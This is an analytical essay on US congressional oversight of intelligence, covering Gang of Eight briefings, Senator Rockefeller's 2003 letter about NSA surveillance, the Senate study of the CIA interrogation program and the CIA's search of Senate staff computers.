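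The power over money is hard to use. The CIA usually pays for the start of a covert action from a contingency reserve that Congress has already funded, so it needs no new approval. But it must ask Congress to refill the reserve, generally every year. As Cumming pointed out, the eight could urge the intelligence committees to refuse, but only if they told the committees about the action. Members who feel bound to keep a briefing from their colleagues have mostly given up this power.

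Critics object first that the eight lack the expertise to judge what they hear. The Senate report on the 1980 law had already said that the committee leaders "have special expertise and responsibility in intelligence matters". These leaders may well know enough to ask whether an operation is wise, but its legality is often a technical question. A member who is not a specialist will struggle to spot the weak point in a legal argument after hearing it once, with nobody to consult. Since 2010 agencies have had to give the committees the legal basis for a covert action on request, but a committee that has only a general description of the action may not know what to ask for.

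Critics also complain that members leave briefings without a record. The 2010 changes help somewhat by requiring that the finding and later notices be in writing and that the President keep a list of who was told and when. But the President holds the list, and it need not include what officials said or what members asked, so it will not settle a later dispute between a member and an official over whether the member objected.

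The third complaint is that restricted briefings are overused. Dennis Blair, nominated in 2009 as Director of National Intelligence, told the Senate that the Bush administration had used them for two programs that were not covert actions: warrantless surveillance by the National Security Agency, and CIA detention and interrogation. Leon Panetta, the nominee for CIA director, agreed about the surveillance. But the Federation of American Scientists noted that neither man had yet seen the classified details, and former CIA director Michael Hayden said the interrogation program "began life as a covert action".

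Clapper and Panetta promised to restrict briefings only in exceptional cases. Nobody outside government can check whether officials have kept such promises. In 2013, Erwin still listed three questions as open: whether Presidents had used notice to the eight members only for covert actions, whether they had given the required reasons, and whether the eight had ever decided to inform the committees.

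### What became of the reform proposals

In January 2010, with changes pending in both chambers, Cumming set out six options for Congress. Most of them failed.

| Option | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Let each intelligence committee decide, under its own written procedures, whether all its members need access | The House committee approved it in 2009. The White House threatened a veto, and Congress left it out of the 2010 law. |
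| Keep the eight, but tell all committee members when notice is limited, why, and the action's main features | Congress enacted a weaker version in 2010, with a general description and no clear duty to give the other members reasons. |
| Let the chair and senior minority member decide whether to accept a President's request for limits, with the President prevailing if they disagree | The House committee rejected it in 2009. |
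| Keep the eight, but write in conditions, such as letting them take notes and decide when to tell the committees | Congress enacted written reasons and the 180-day review. Section 3093 does not mention notes, and the eight do not control the timing. |
| Replace the eight with the four committee leaders, who could consult staff and party leaders | Not enacted |
| Tell the full committees about every covert action | Not enacted |

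The White House argued that the House committee's plan would undermine "a long tradition spanning decades of comity" between the branches. The Federation of American Scientists replied that the tradition had begun only in 1980 and that Congress had already adjusted it in 1991. Republicans on the House committee objected, more persuasively, that the plan had no means of settling a dispute between a committee and a President who thought an operation too sensitive to share. Such a President could have withheld advance notice, which would have returned Congress to its position in 1980.

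Erwin's summary that the House accepted the Senate's proposals is roughly right, but the law also includes ideas from the House bill, such as the record of who was told. It also leaves out some of what the Senate committee wanted. The committee would have required Presidents to report any change to a covert action, while the law still requires reports only of "significant" ones.

### The House Intelligence Committee's own limits

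After 2010 the House Intelligence Committee made it easier for the executive branch to restrict what its members see. The committee rules proposed in 2011 gave every member access "at all times" to all classified material the committee received, and the 2015 rules did the same. By 2019 the rules allowed the chair, after consulting the senior minority member, to agree to restrict what other members and staff saw if the executive branch sought to limit access. Any restriction had to apply equally to both parties.

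The 2023 rules, printed in the Congressional Record (2023), dropped the requirement of equal treatment. They also made an exception for material limited to the Gang of Eight and required the executive branch to put its requests in writing. The House Intelligence Committee's *HPSCI Rules 119th Congress*, adopted in 2025, keeps all three changes.

This power is broader than the President's power under section 3093. It covers any classified material, does not require extraordinary circumstances and has no time limit. A request need only accord with "existing law or policy", and the executive branch writes much of the policy. The chair must consult the senior minority member but does not need that member's consent. One argument for the arrangement is that the chair can refuse a request, so the final decision stays in Congress. Another is that an agency might hand over a document it would otherwise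 have withheld, knowing that the chair could restrict access to it.

Representatives who aren't on the committee face more obstacles. They must apply in writing and explain why they need the material, and the committee then votes. The 2025 rules require the committee to consult the Director of National Intelligence before deciding, which was optional under the 2023 rules. The committee must also notify the agency that supplied the material when it grants access. The executive branch can also ask the chair to limit these representatives' access, and the committee keeps any notes they take. The committee amended its rules in March 2026, according to Legis1's *House Intelligence Committee Votes to Unseal 2019 Atkinson Transcripts* (2026), but two months later the Congressional Research Service still described access as subject to executive requests.

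The Senate committee has kept the older approach. Its 2025 rules, in the Congressional Record's *U.S. Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Rules of Procedure* (2025), give every member access "at all times" to papers and other material from any source, with no provision for executive requests. Members can also share most classified information, without asking permission, with other senators and cleared Senate staff who need it for official work. But the access rule covers only material the committee has received, so if an official briefs the chairman and vice chairman aloud and leaves no papers, the other members have nothing to read.

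## Senator Rockefeller's letter of July 2003

Senator John Rockefeller, a West Virginia Democrat, became vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee in January 2003. That July he attended a restricted briefing on a National Security Agency (NSA) surveillance program, and the same day he wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he could not evaluate what he had heard. When Rockefeller published the letter in 2005, the committee's Republican chairman replied that a senator has real power over the executive branch and that Rockefeller had used none of it.

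### The program and its briefings

President George W. Bush authorized the program on October 4, 2001. It let the NSA intercept calls and e-mails entering or leaving the United States without a court order, if there was a reasonable basis to conclude that one party belonged to al-Qaeda or a related group. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) ordinarily required a special court's order for such wiretaps. The NSA also collected bulk records of who had called or e-mailed whom, and when, according to *Review of Senator John D. Rockefeller's Service on the Senate Select Committee*, a 2014 staff memorandum by Adler, Ekberg and colleagues.

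Congress later ordered the Inspectors General of five agencies to review the program. Their *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009) includes the NSA's count of about 49 briefings for members of Congress and their staff between October 2001 and January 2007, 17 of them before the press disclosed the program in December 2005. The first, on October 25, 2001, was for the Gang of Four. A later one included the two senior members of the Senate's Defense Appropriations subcommittee.

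Few members heard any of the 17 briefings. In October 2002, 13 of the 15 members of the Senate committee and 18 of the 20 on the House committee did not know the program existed. The two committees were then jointly investigating the September 11 attacks, including the NSA's performance. General Michael Hayden, the agency's director, told them at a public hearing that month to ask their constituents where the line between security and liberty should be.

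Rockefeller received four or five briefings before the disclosure. Adler and colleagues list five, in January and July 2003, March 2004, and February and September 2005, but his staff told UPI in 2005 that the July 2003 briefing was his first.

### What Rockefeller wrote

Rockefeller wrote the letter by hand, since a typist would have been one more person who knew about the program. According to a book by James Risen, one of the reporters who exposed the program, Rockefeller had told the White House that he planned to object in writing, and officials replied that he would have to write the letter himself.

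Rockefeller began by telling Cheney that the activities they had discussed "raise profound oversight issues". He did not describe the activities, which later made it possible to publish the letter.

He then pointed out that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney". This mattered because a member needed technical knowledge to judge whether the NSA was picking out the right calls, and legal knowledge to judge whether the program violated FISA. Until 2003 only one lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, John Yoo, knew about the program, and he wrote the opinions that supported it. Later that year two other officials, Patrick Philbin and Jack Goldsmith, reviewed his work. Yoo had argued that FISA did not cover wartime operations, but he had not mentioned a section of FISA that allows wiretaps without a warrant for 15 days after a declaration of war. He had also described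 some of the NSA's activities inaccurately. A competent lawyer could have found the omission by comparing the opinion with the statute. Rockefeller had no access to the opinion and could not ask a lawyer about it.

He next complained about "my inability to consult staff or counsel on my own". Before writing the letter, he talked to Chris Mellon, the committee's Democratic staff director, but didn't reveal what the briefing was about. Mellon could therefore advise him on how to complain, but hardly on whether the program was legal.

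Rockefeller wrote that he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities". The meeting had reminded him of Total Information Awareness, John Poindexter's Pentagon project to search large collections of records for signs of terrorism, and this made him more worried about where the administration was heading. He said he could not settle his doubts without more information and independent legal and technical advice.

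The letter was a weak protest. Rockefeller did not ask Cheney to stop or change the program, and he made no specific request, such as permission to show the legal opinions to the committee's counsel, so Cheney could read it and do nothing. According to Adler and colleagues, Cheney never replied. Risen, in a passage reproduced by the digital rights group EFF, also found no evidence of a reply. Nearly eight months passed before the committee's leaders had another briefing on the program.

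Rockefeller also told Cheney that he was keeping a sealed copy in the committee's secure space as a record of what he had written. He needed one because members could not take notes. If the program became public, officials could say that the vice chairman had known about it and not objected, and without the copy he would have had only his memory to answer them with. Keeping it in the secure space also protected him against a charge of mishandling secrets.

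A dispute over the next briefing shows that Rockefeller had reason to worry. By March 2004 the Justice Department was refusing to certify that part of the program was legal. On March 10 the White House called in the whole Gang of Eight, without inviting anyone from the department. Alberto Gonzales, then White House counsel, told the inspectors general that the members' consensus was that the program should continue. Hayden cited their support as one of his reasons for continuing the program the next day, according to a draft NSA report that Edward Snowden later leaked. Rockefeller, Representative Nancy Pelosi and Senator Tom Daschle denied that there was such a consensus. The inspectors general relied on Gonzales's notes and his later account and did not try to interview the members.

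### Pelosi's earlier letter

Pelosi, then the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, had written to Hayden on October 11, 2001. Ten days earlier, he had told the committee that the NSA had been taking an "expansive view" of its surveillance authority since the attacks. The Office of Nancy Pelosi's *IGs' Report on President Bush's Warrantless Surveillance Program* (2009) reprints her letter with deletions. She said she had told her staff to find out more after the briefing, but they could not get answers, partly because of how officials were interpreting a new presidential directive on sharing information with Congress. She asked Hayden whether the NSA had "specific presidential authorization" for what it was doing, and on what legal analysis.

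Pelosi could ask a more precise question than Rockefeller because she had heard Hayden at an ordinary committee briefing and could have her staff pursue the details. She also got an answer within a week, but the public part of it was not much use. Hayden wrote that he had used his own authorities to adjust the NSA's collection and reporting. The President had signed the secret authorization a week before Pelosi wrote, though according to EFF she did not know this. The public part of Hayden's reply does not mention the authorization, but the deleted part may.

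She wrote her letter two weeks before her first briefing on the program that Rockefeller heard about, so it is not quite a protest against that program. In December 2005 she said that she had raised strong concerns in a classified letter when she learned of the activities Bush had authorized. That does not fit the date of this letter, unless she wrote another. Because her letter was classified, she could not publish it when Rockefeller published his. It came out two weeks later, after it was declassified (Shrader, 2006, *Intelligence panel had clue about spying*).

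### The release and Roberts's reply

The New York Times disclosed the program on December 15, 2005. Two days later Bush confirmed part of it and said that leaders in Congress had heard about it "more than a dozen times". He repeated this at a press conference on December 19, according to JURIST's *Democrats say they never approved NSA domestic spying program* (2005). The number was accurate by the NSA's later count. But in *Reid Statement on Administration Consultation on Secret Surveillance Program* (2005), Senate Democratic leader Harry Reid called it very misleading as evidence of consultation, because 96 of 100 senators had probably learned of the program from the newspaper.

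Rockefeller released his letter the same day, after Hayden confirmed that it contained nothing classified. In a statement quoted by beSpacific's *AG, VP Issue Statements on Legal Underpinnings of Electronic Surveillance Program*, he said that the administration had never given the members it briefed a chance to approve or disapprove the program. *Democrats say briefings on domestic wiretapping weren't approvals* (Shrader, 2005) reports that the White House press secretary, Scott McClellan, would say only, "They were briefed and informed". Both statements can be true, because officials can inform a member of a decision without asking for the member's view. In that case, the briefing is poor evidence that anyone was checking the program.

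Members also disagreed with Hayden about how much he had told them. Bob Graham, who had led the Senate committee in 2001, did not remember hearing that the program would involve people inside the United States. Daschle complained of important omissions. "You don't even know what questions to ask", he told Newsweek (quoted by Kalven in *CNN's Ensor suggested Rockefeller was disingenuous in criticism of administration briefings*). Hayden insisted in 2009 that in every briefing he had made sure members understood the program's scope. "They've got to know this is bigger than a bread box", he recalled saying, according to HuffPost's *Bush's Secret Spy Programs*. There is no public record of the briefings, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

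Senator Pat Roberts of Kansas, the committee's chairman, answered Rockefeller on December 20 in a statement reprinted in The American Spectator's *Roberts Rakes Rockefeller*. He wrote that a senator has significant tools for influencing the executive branch, and that "Feigning helplessness is not one of those tools." He said Rockefeller could have gone to him or to other members who knew about the program, objected to Cheney in person, or proposed legislation. Instead, according to Roberts, Rockefeller had kept a letter in a vault for two and a half years and often expressed support for the program to Cheney, most recently two weeks earlier.

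Rockefeller told The Washington Times (2005) that the real question was whether the administration had met its legal duty to inform Congress. That is an important question, but raising it does not answer Roberts's point.

### What could Rockefeller have done?

Rockefeller may well have objected in person. He wrote to Cheney "to reiterate my concerns" about matters they had discussed that day, which suggests he had raised them at the briefing. Roberts, who was also there, remembered no objection at any of the "many briefings" he and Rockefeller had attended together, though there were at most five. Hayden told the Inspectors General that no member had suggested stopping the program. These accounts could all be true, since a member can express doubts without asking for the program to be stopped.

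Roberts had a stronger argument about going to other members. NBC News' *A glimpse inside the supersecret world of intel* reports that the Gang of Four could discuss the program among themselves, but not with anyone else. A letter from two or more of them would have been harder to ignore. There is no sign that Rockefeller tried to arrange one, and his staff's account mentions no second letter before the program became public.

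But the other three were also politicians who could not consult a lawyer about the program. Porter Goss, the House chairman, later told Frontline that few new committee members knew much about intelligence, that Hayden was very good at explaining it to novices, and that "you really wanted to believe" him. Roberts did not welcome Rockefeller's January 2006 request for an inquiry, and in February Rockefeller complained that Roberts had used a procedural maneuver to prevent a vote on it. The committee rejected the proposal on March 7 (Rockefeller 2006, *Vice Chairman Rockefeller's Reaction to Senate Intelligence Committee Action Today*). By then the program was public and a partisan issue, so a private request in 2003 might have gone better.

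Withholding money would have been harder, since Rockefeller had one vote on a committee with a Republican majority and could not tell most of its members why he wanted a cut. Congress cut off most of the money for Total Information Awareness that autumn, but newspapers had covered that project since 2002 and members could debate it openly. The committee's annual bill was also an unreliable way to impose a limit. In December 2005 the Senate still had not passed that year's version, which the committee had approved in September, as Rockefeller (2005) complained in *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2006*. The two appropriators who had been briefed were better placed than he was to act on the funding.

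Rockefeller could have proposed a change to surveillance law without mentioning the program. In the spring of 2005 the committee held three public hearings on surveillance powers that were about to expire. An amendment restating that FISA was the only lawful route for such wiretaps would have revealed nothing, and it would have forced the administration either to accept the limit or to explain its opposition. Congress tightened that part of FISA in 2008, with his active support. This is the best argument for Roberts's view, although the administration's lawyers had already found a way around the existing wording and might have found a way around new wording too.

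The Senate also has a procedure for making secrets public, in section 8 of S.Res. 400, the 1976 resolution that created the Intelligence Committee:

1. The committee votes that disclosing information in its possession would serve the public interest.
2. If the information is classified and the executive branch wants it kept secret, the committee notifies the President, who has five days to object personally and in writing.
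3. If the President objects, the committee can refer the question to the full Senate, which debates it in closed session and decides.

Rockefeller would have needed some Republicans to join him at the first step, and to win them over he would have had to describe the program to them. It is unclear whether what he had heard at a briefing counted as information in the committee's possession. He also was not looking for publicity. Two months after writing to Cheney, he and Roberts refused Graham's request to seek declassification of a chapter of the September 11 inquiry, partly because releasing it might harm sources or methods.

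Rockefeller could have described the program on the Senate floor without fear of prosecution. The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause provides that members "shall not be questioned in any other Place" for what they say in Congress. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting. The Supreme Court held in *Gravel v. United States* (1972) that the clause protected him and his aide for their part in that meeting, but not for arranging the papers' private publication. The Senate could still have punished Rockefeller, and he would have been exposing an operation against al-Qaeda that he said he didn't understand well enough to judge.

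Rockefeller may also have had a quieter option, which Roberts did not mention. In *Gravel*, the Court protected an aide who helps with a senator's legislative work, so Rockefeller could probably have asked one of the committee's cleared lawyers whether the program was legal without either of them facing prosecution. No statute clearly forbade this, though the White House might have responded by leaving him out of later briefings on this and other subjects. He received only one more briefing on this program in the next year and a half, so he would have missed little on this subject. The lawyer would not have had Yoo's opinions, but could have read FISA and found the 15-day rule.

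Roberts was partly right that Rockefeller could have done more than he did. "Prohibited from doing anything", Roberts's summary of Rockefeller's position, would overstate the limits on him. But to use most of the formal tools, Rockefeller would have had to persuade people without being allowed to tell them what he knew.

### Was it lawful to brief so few?

Cumming (2006) concluded in *Statutory Procedures Under Which Congress Is To Be Informed* that the NSA program looked more like intelligence collection than covert action, so telling only the leaders "would appear to be inconsistent with the law". Senator Mike DeWine, a Republican on the Intelligence Committee, also said at a February 2006 hearing that the eight-member rule applied only to covert action (Aftergood, 2006).

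Gonzales, by then Attorney General, based the administration's main defense on the "due regard" clause about protecting sources and methods, as Harvard's Belfer Center recounts. This defense did not depend on calling the program a covert action. The administration also said that briefing only the leaders was common practice for such programs. Cumming acknowledged that committee leaders had accepted the practice before, but pointed out that the Senate's 1980 report on the clause described withholding "certain sensitive aspects" of a program in extremely rare cases and did not recognize a right to conceal the program's existence.

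Peter Hoekstra, who chaired the House committee, criticized Cumming's memorandum in a letter published by the House Intelligence Committee (2006). He argued that the statute requires notice to the committees and never mentions individual members, and that chairmen routinely receive reports on a committee's behalf. He also cited a section that requires the President and the committees to establish procedures for reporting, and said that the briefings had followed the practices they had developed.

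Hoekstra was right that the statute does not mention individual members. But if telling the chairman always counted as telling the committee, Congress would have had no reason to write its exception for covert actions. In his other argument, he treated a practice that a few leaders had accepted as a procedure the committees had adopted. When a chairman receives a report on behalf of a committee, the other members can normally read it afterward, but here the administration had forbidden the leaders to share what they heard.

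Senator Dianne Feinstein, who sat on the Senate committee and had not heard about the program, raised a further problem in *The PATRIOT Act* (Feinstein 2005). She told the Senate that in 2001 the committee had discussed telling only its leaders, and had then added a requirement that reports on significant planned activities be in writing, with the relevant facts and an explanation of their importance. An oral briefing without notes does not meet that requirement. The critics had the better reading of the law on both points, though the "due regard" clause is vague enough that a court might have accepted some limits.

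Secrecy became a weaker reason for the limits after Bush confirmed the program. Representative Jane Harman said that Hayden was ready to brief the full committee on December 18, 2005, but that Andrew Card, the White House chief of staff, refused permission.

In March 2006 the White House agreed to let seven members of the Senate committee oversee the program, and in May it extended access to the rest. Three aides also got access, but the Democrats' counsel did not. Rockefeller had asked in February for the presidential orders and the legal opinions, but by September he had received only a faxed copy of the administration's talking points.

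Rockefeller became chairman in January 2007 and still had to wait for the orders and legal opinions. "They control it. All of it", he said of intelligence as chairman, in an interview quoted by Techdirt's *There Is No Oversight*. But Mike Rogers, a later chairman of the House committee, said in the CIA's *Interview Former Chairman Rogers* that he never needed a subpoena because "If I asked, I got it." Rogers credited the trust he had built with the agencies. Rockefeller had different leverage in 2007, because the administration wanted a new surveillance law that would also protect telephone companies from lawsuits over the program. It gave his committee the documents on October 9, nine days before the committee met to vote on the bill.

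## The CIA detention program before and after staff had access

Between 2002 and January 2009 the CIA held at least 119 people in secret prisons abroad. It subjected 39 of them to what it called "enhanced interrogation techniques", which included waterboarding and days without sleep. For the first four years the agency briefed mainly the leaders of the two intelligence committees. Senate staff later read the CIA's own records of the interrogations, which contradicted much of what officials had said in the briefings.

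### Who heard what, 2002 to 2006

The CIA took custody of its first detainee, Abu Zubaydah, in March 2002. The Senate committee asked about his interrogation that year, but according to Adler and colleagues, the CIA did not reveal that officials were discussing harsher methods. The Justice Department approved the methods on August 1, and interrogators used them on him almost continuously from August 4 to 21. The CIA first briefed committee leaders on the methods in September.

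Adler and colleagues give these dates:

| Date | Who attended | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| September 4, 2002 | Porter Goss and Nancy Pelosi, the House committee's leaders | Disputed |
| September 27, 2002 | Bob Graham and Richard Shelby, the Senate committee's leaders, and their staff directors | The CIA's record nearly copies its record of the House briefing |
| February 4, 2003 | Pat Roberts, the new Senate chairman, and both parties' staff directors | The techniques, and the videotaping of two detainees' interrogations |
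| September 4, 2003 | Roberts, Rockefeller and their staff directors, if the briefing took place | Slides comparing the techniques |
| July 15, 2004 | Roberts, Rockefeller and their staff directors | A critical report by the CIA's inspector general, and intelligence the CIA credited to the techniques |
| March 7, 2005 | Rockefeller and his staff director | The techniques and their effectiveness |
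| September 6, 2006 | The full Senate committee | The program, which President Bush made public later that day |

The usual restrictions on aides and note-taking did not always apply. Aides attended several of these briefings, and Rockefeller took seven pages of notes in March 2005. But the members and their aides had only the CIA's account of the interrogations.

Requests for more information usually failed. Graham asked for more several times after his briefing. The Center for Public Integrity's *Senate report says CIA repeatedly misled policymakers about interrogation program* (2014) reports that CIA staff discussed by e-mail how to "get off the hook on the cheap", and that the agency put off further briefings until he had left the committee. In 2003 the CIA declined to answer members' questions about the interrogation of Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the planner of the September 11 attacks.

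In June 2004 the CIA gave its inspector general's report to Roberts, Rockefeller and their staff directors, on condition that they not share it with other members. The Justice Department's 2002 opinion approving waterboarding and other specific methods was attached to the report. Senator Carl Levin, another committee member, repeatedly asked for that opinion without knowing that the committee's leaders had it. The full committee could not read it until the spring of 2007.

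Congress itself turned down one important request for an investigation. In March 2005 all seven Democrats on the Senate committee asked Roberts for one. Vice President Cheney opposed the idea, and the committee's Republican majority refused. On November 8 the full Senate voted 55 to 43 against an independent commission.

The CIA destroyed its interrogation videotapes the next day. Rockefeller had asked about taping in March, and his notes indicate that Jose Rodriguez, who ran the CIA's Counterterrorism Center, did not tell him the tapes existed. But according to a list the CIA compiled in 2009, Roberts and both staff directors, including Rockefeller's own at the time, had heard about the tapes in February 2003. The list contains at least one mistake about who attended a briefing.

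### What did Pelosi hear?

In the spring of 2009, Republicans defending the program argued that Pelosi, by then Speaker, had known about the harsh methods since 2002. She replied that the CIA had not told her about their character and extent, and accused it of "misleading the Congress of the United States" (Common Dreams, *CIA*, 2009). According to the national security blog emptywheel, she said officials had told her only that interrogators might use the techniques in the future.

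Goss disagreed, writing that senior members had heard about the program in the fall of 2002, "including the development of" the techniques (quoted in emptywheel's *WaPo doubles down on conflict over truth*, 2009). But officials could have described that development without saying that interrogators had already used the techniques.

The best evidence is an internal CIA e-mail, quoted by Adler and colleagues from the Senate study, which records that people at the House briefing "questioned the legality of these techniques if other countries would use them". The officials must therefore have described the methods in some detail, and at least one listener had doubts. The e-mail does not identify who raised the question, and it is consistent with Pelosi's claim that she heard only about possible future use. If she is right, the briefing was seriously misleading, because interrogators had already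 used the techniques on Abu Zubaydah for 17 days in August.

The CIA's official record of the briefing is one paragraph long, and someone deleted the question about legality from it. According to emptywheel, the agency also once claimed to have briefed the four leaders in April 2002, but withdrew the claim when challenged. Neither the CIA nor Pelosi can prove from these records whether the agency told her about the August interrogations.

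### How staff got to read the records

The New York Times revealed in December 2007 that the CIA had destroyed the tapes. Michael Hayden, by then CIA director, told the Senate committee that destroying them had been acceptable, partly because Congress had not asked to see them. He offered the committee the CIA's cables about the taped interrogations instead, calling them "a more than adequate representation of the tapes". Rockefeller, now chairman, and Kit Bond, the senior Republican, each assigned two aides to read the cables.

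The aides finished their summary of the cables in early 2009. In her speech to the Senate as committee chairman, *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation*, Feinstein (2014) said the summary was starkly different from Hayden's testimony. In March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 to examine the whole program.

According to the foreword to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014), a small group of staff read more than six million pages of cables, e-mails, memoranda and interview transcripts from early 2009 to late 2012. The CIA insisted that they do this at a building it leased rather than in the committee's offices. The committee approved the study by 9 votes to 6 in December 2012. The full study runs to more than 6,700 pages, but only a summary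 of about 500 pages is public.

The records contradicted the briefings on three important points.

Interrogators treated detainees more harshly than Hayden had suggested at the 2006 briefing. Feinstein recalled that he mentioned a "tummy slap" and presented the techniques as minimally harmful and clinically applied. The cables described interrogators using several techniques on Abu Zubaydah at once, day and night. Interrogators kept one detainee awake for 180 hours. Even the cables were incomplete. The Federation of American Scientists' *CIA Torture Report* points out that some of what happened during Abu Zubaydah's waterboarding appears only in e-mails. The staff would have missed it if they had relied on the records Hayden considered adequate.

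The records also suggested a different reason for the tapes' destruction. According to Feinstein, e-mails show that the CIA destroyed them shortly after its lawyers raised concerns that Congress might find out about them. This makes Hayden's point that Congress had never asked for the tapes a poor defense.

The third contradiction was about results. The CIA had told Congress and the Justice Department that the techniques produced "otherwise unavailable" intelligence. The staff checked 20 successes the agency had cited and rejected all of them. In each case, the government already had the information from elsewhere, the detainee's information had played no part, or the plot was not a real threat.

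### The CIA's reply and the minority's

The CIA replied in June 2013. It accepted that it had managed the program badly at first but said it had corrected this by early 2003. MPR News' *Report says CIA misled Senate, White House on interrogation program* (2014) reported that John Brennan, the CIA's director, rejected the two main findings, that the program was ineffective and that the CIA had misled others in government. He said that interrogations of detainees who had undergone the techniques produced intelligence. This is narrower than the CIA's original claim, because a detainee might have given the same information without the techniques.

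Six Republicans on the committee went further in *Minority Views* (Chambliss, Burr and colleagues, 2014). They disputed most of the 20 cases and said the study was wrong to find that the CIA had impeded congressional oversight. They argued, for example, that Abu Zubaydah's information helped Pakistani authorities capture Ramzi bin al-Shibh, another al-Qaeda figure, in September 2002, whereas the study had found no connection.

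The two sides often applied different tests. The minority usually tried to show that a detainee's information had helped, while the CIA had claimed that the information was unavailable elsewhere. Evidence that it helped is a good answer to the study's statements that the techniques played "no role", but it doesn't show that the information was unavailable elsewhere. In one case the agency conceded that it had wrongly credited Mohammed's interrogation with helping to catch Saleh al-Marri, who had been arrested more than a year before Mohammed was captured.

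They also disagreed about when the harsh treatment began. The study credited some of Abu Zubaydah's information to ordinary questioning by the FBI in April 2002, before the Justice Department approved the techniques. Chambliss and colleagues replied that interrogators had already kept him awake for about 126 of the previous 136 hours. This is a fair objection to the study's method, but it also means the CIA was using harsh methods more than three months before the legal approval and nearly five months before it briefed any committee leader.

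The minority's main complaint about procedure was that the staff interviewed no CIA officers. The Justice Department had expanded a criminal inquiry into the interrogations in August 2009, and the CIA would not order employees to talk while they might face charges. The Republicans withdrew from the study for this reason. They argued that the committee could have called the witnesses once the inquiry closed in August 2012, but did not.

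Feinstein answered that the staff had used interviews the inspector general conducted while the program was running, and that CIA officials had given their views in hearings and in the 2013 response. These are reasonable substitutes for new interviews on many subjects, but the committee kept revising the summary until December 2014, so it had more than two years to question at least the main witnesses. Interviews might have changed its judgments about whether officials meant to mislead anyone, though they could hardly have changed the fact that Hayden's description of the techniques differed from the cables. In fairness to Hayden, the minority noted that he joined the CIA after all but two of the detainees had entered the program, and that no other director briefed every committee member about it.

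### Was access the reason?

Much else changed between the briefings and the study. President Bush made the program public in 2006, which removed the strongest reason for secrecy. Democrats took control of the Senate in 2007, and President Obama ended the program in 2009. The committee refused to investigate in 2005, so it might have learned little then even with full access. When it voted for the study in 2009, it had much less to fear politically from what it might find.

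The four aides' reading of the cables is therefore better evidence than the full study. They began while Bush was President and Hayden ran the CIA, so a new administration cannot explain why the cables differed from Hayden's testimony. The aides worked for both parties, and committee leaders had already been briefed on the interrogations they were reading about. Most of the cables dated from before the leaders' later briefings. The Democratic Senate and the publicity about the tapes may, however, explain why the committee got the cables.

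It is much less clear that earlier access would have stopped the program. Roberts and Rockefeller had the inspector general's report in July 2004. Notes of that month's briefing indicate that they questioned how well the techniques worked but generally supported the CIA's efforts. By March 2005 Rockefeller was asking for an investigation, but most of the harsh interrogations were already over.

### The CIA searches the committee's computers

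The Senate staff still depended on the CIA for their computers. The agency built a network for the study, called RDINet, and owned and ran all of it. The staff could use it only inside the CIA's building and had to keep their notes and drafts on it. In return the CIA let them see unredacted documents, which showed the real names of its officers and the locations of the secret prisons. It had agreed to this after the committee threatened a subpoena.

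In June 2009 the committee asked for a drive that only its staff and CIA technicians could open. Leon Panetta, then the CIA's director, replied that other CIA staff would also need access to load and redact documents. The two sides seem never to have signed a final agreement. In May 2010 the CIA removed 926 documents from the Senate side of the network without asking the committee, saying it had put them there by mistake. The White House reviewed them for executive privilege, and the agency returned most but not all of them.

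A worse dispute began over the "Panetta Review", a set of summaries of the documents that CIA employees had written for Panetta. The committee requested a copy in November 2013, and the CIA refused, citing privilege. CIA lawyers suspected that the committee's staff already had a copy, partly because a draft of the study used similar language.

1. On about January 9, 2014, CIA technicians working for two of the agency's lawyers searched the network and found the summaries on the Senate majority's drive.
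2. The lawyers asked the CIA's monitoring team to find out whether the Senate staff had opened or printed them.
3. On January 14 Brennan ordered a halt. The next day he told Feinstein about the documents and proposed a joint review, which the committee declined.
4. The CIA's Office of Security investigated anyway. It ran a keyword search of all the majority staff's e-mails on the network and read some of them.
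5. On February 7 the CIA's acting general counsel reported the Senate staff to the Justice Department for possible crimes.

In July the CIA Office of Inspector General's *Summary of Report* (2014) concluded that the two lawyers and three technicians had "improperly accessed or caused access to" the Senate drives. It also found no factual support for the report of possible crimes, because its author had received inaccurate information. Dilanian (2014) reported that Brennan then apologized to the committee's leaders, after months of defending the agency. The Justice Department brought no charges against either side. An unnamed Senate aide told PBS that this was partly because the Senate's computers were on a CIA network that the agency was entitled to monitor.

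Brennan then convened an accountability board, which disagreed with the inspector general. The CIA's *Final Report of the Rendition, Detention, and Interrogation Network Agency Accountability Board* (2015) found that the five employees had acted reasonably and recommended no discipline. It accepted that reading the e-mails was wrong, but blamed poor communication and said the CIA had seen only five messages, none of them important.

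The two reports differ mainly over what the CIA and the committee had agreed. The inspector general read the 2009 letters as showing a "common understanding" that only technicians could enter the Senate drives, and only to run the network. The board replied that the CIA had often searched those drives for its own documents, sometimes at the request of Senate staff. At each login, staff also clicked past a warning that use "may be monitored and you have no expectation of privacy", and the CIA had a legal duty to protect the secrets on the network.

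The board was right that nobody had agreed what to do about a suspected breach. But most of its examples are routine searches for misplaced files, and a Senate employee who asks for help finding a document has not consented to an investigation of the staff. The CIA also had an interest in the outcome, because it was trying to learn how its overseers had obtained summaries it had refused to give them. Feinstein had protested to the White House about the removals in 2010, and the White House had agreed that the CIA should not remove documents again without telling the Senate. After that, the lawyers had good reason to go to the committee before searching its drive.

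Neither inquiry examined the Senate staff's conduct, so neither settled whether they were entitled to the summaries. CIA security analysts concluded that someone had copied the files from a part of the network closed to the staff. A search tool that the CIA had installed at the staff's request exposed restricted documents because of a fault that the agency did not fix until April 2013. The board recommended that the CIA get signed terms for any future network it shares with another branch, covering who owns it, who monitors it and how to report a breach.

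## The Justice Department investigators who were refused clearance

In 2006 the Justice Department's ethics office had to close an inquiry into the lawyers who had approved the NSA surveillance program, because President Bush would not let its investigators see the documents. The department already had the documents, and nobody had suggested that the investigators were untrustworthy. The Senate staff who studied the CIA's interrogations, by contrast, were allowed to read the records.

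### Four months of requests

The Office of Professional Responsibility investigates misconduct by the Justice Department's lawyers and can recommend discipline. The department set it up in 1975, after the Watergate scandal implicated some department officials. The office reports to the Attorney General and the Deputy Attorney General, so it is not independent.

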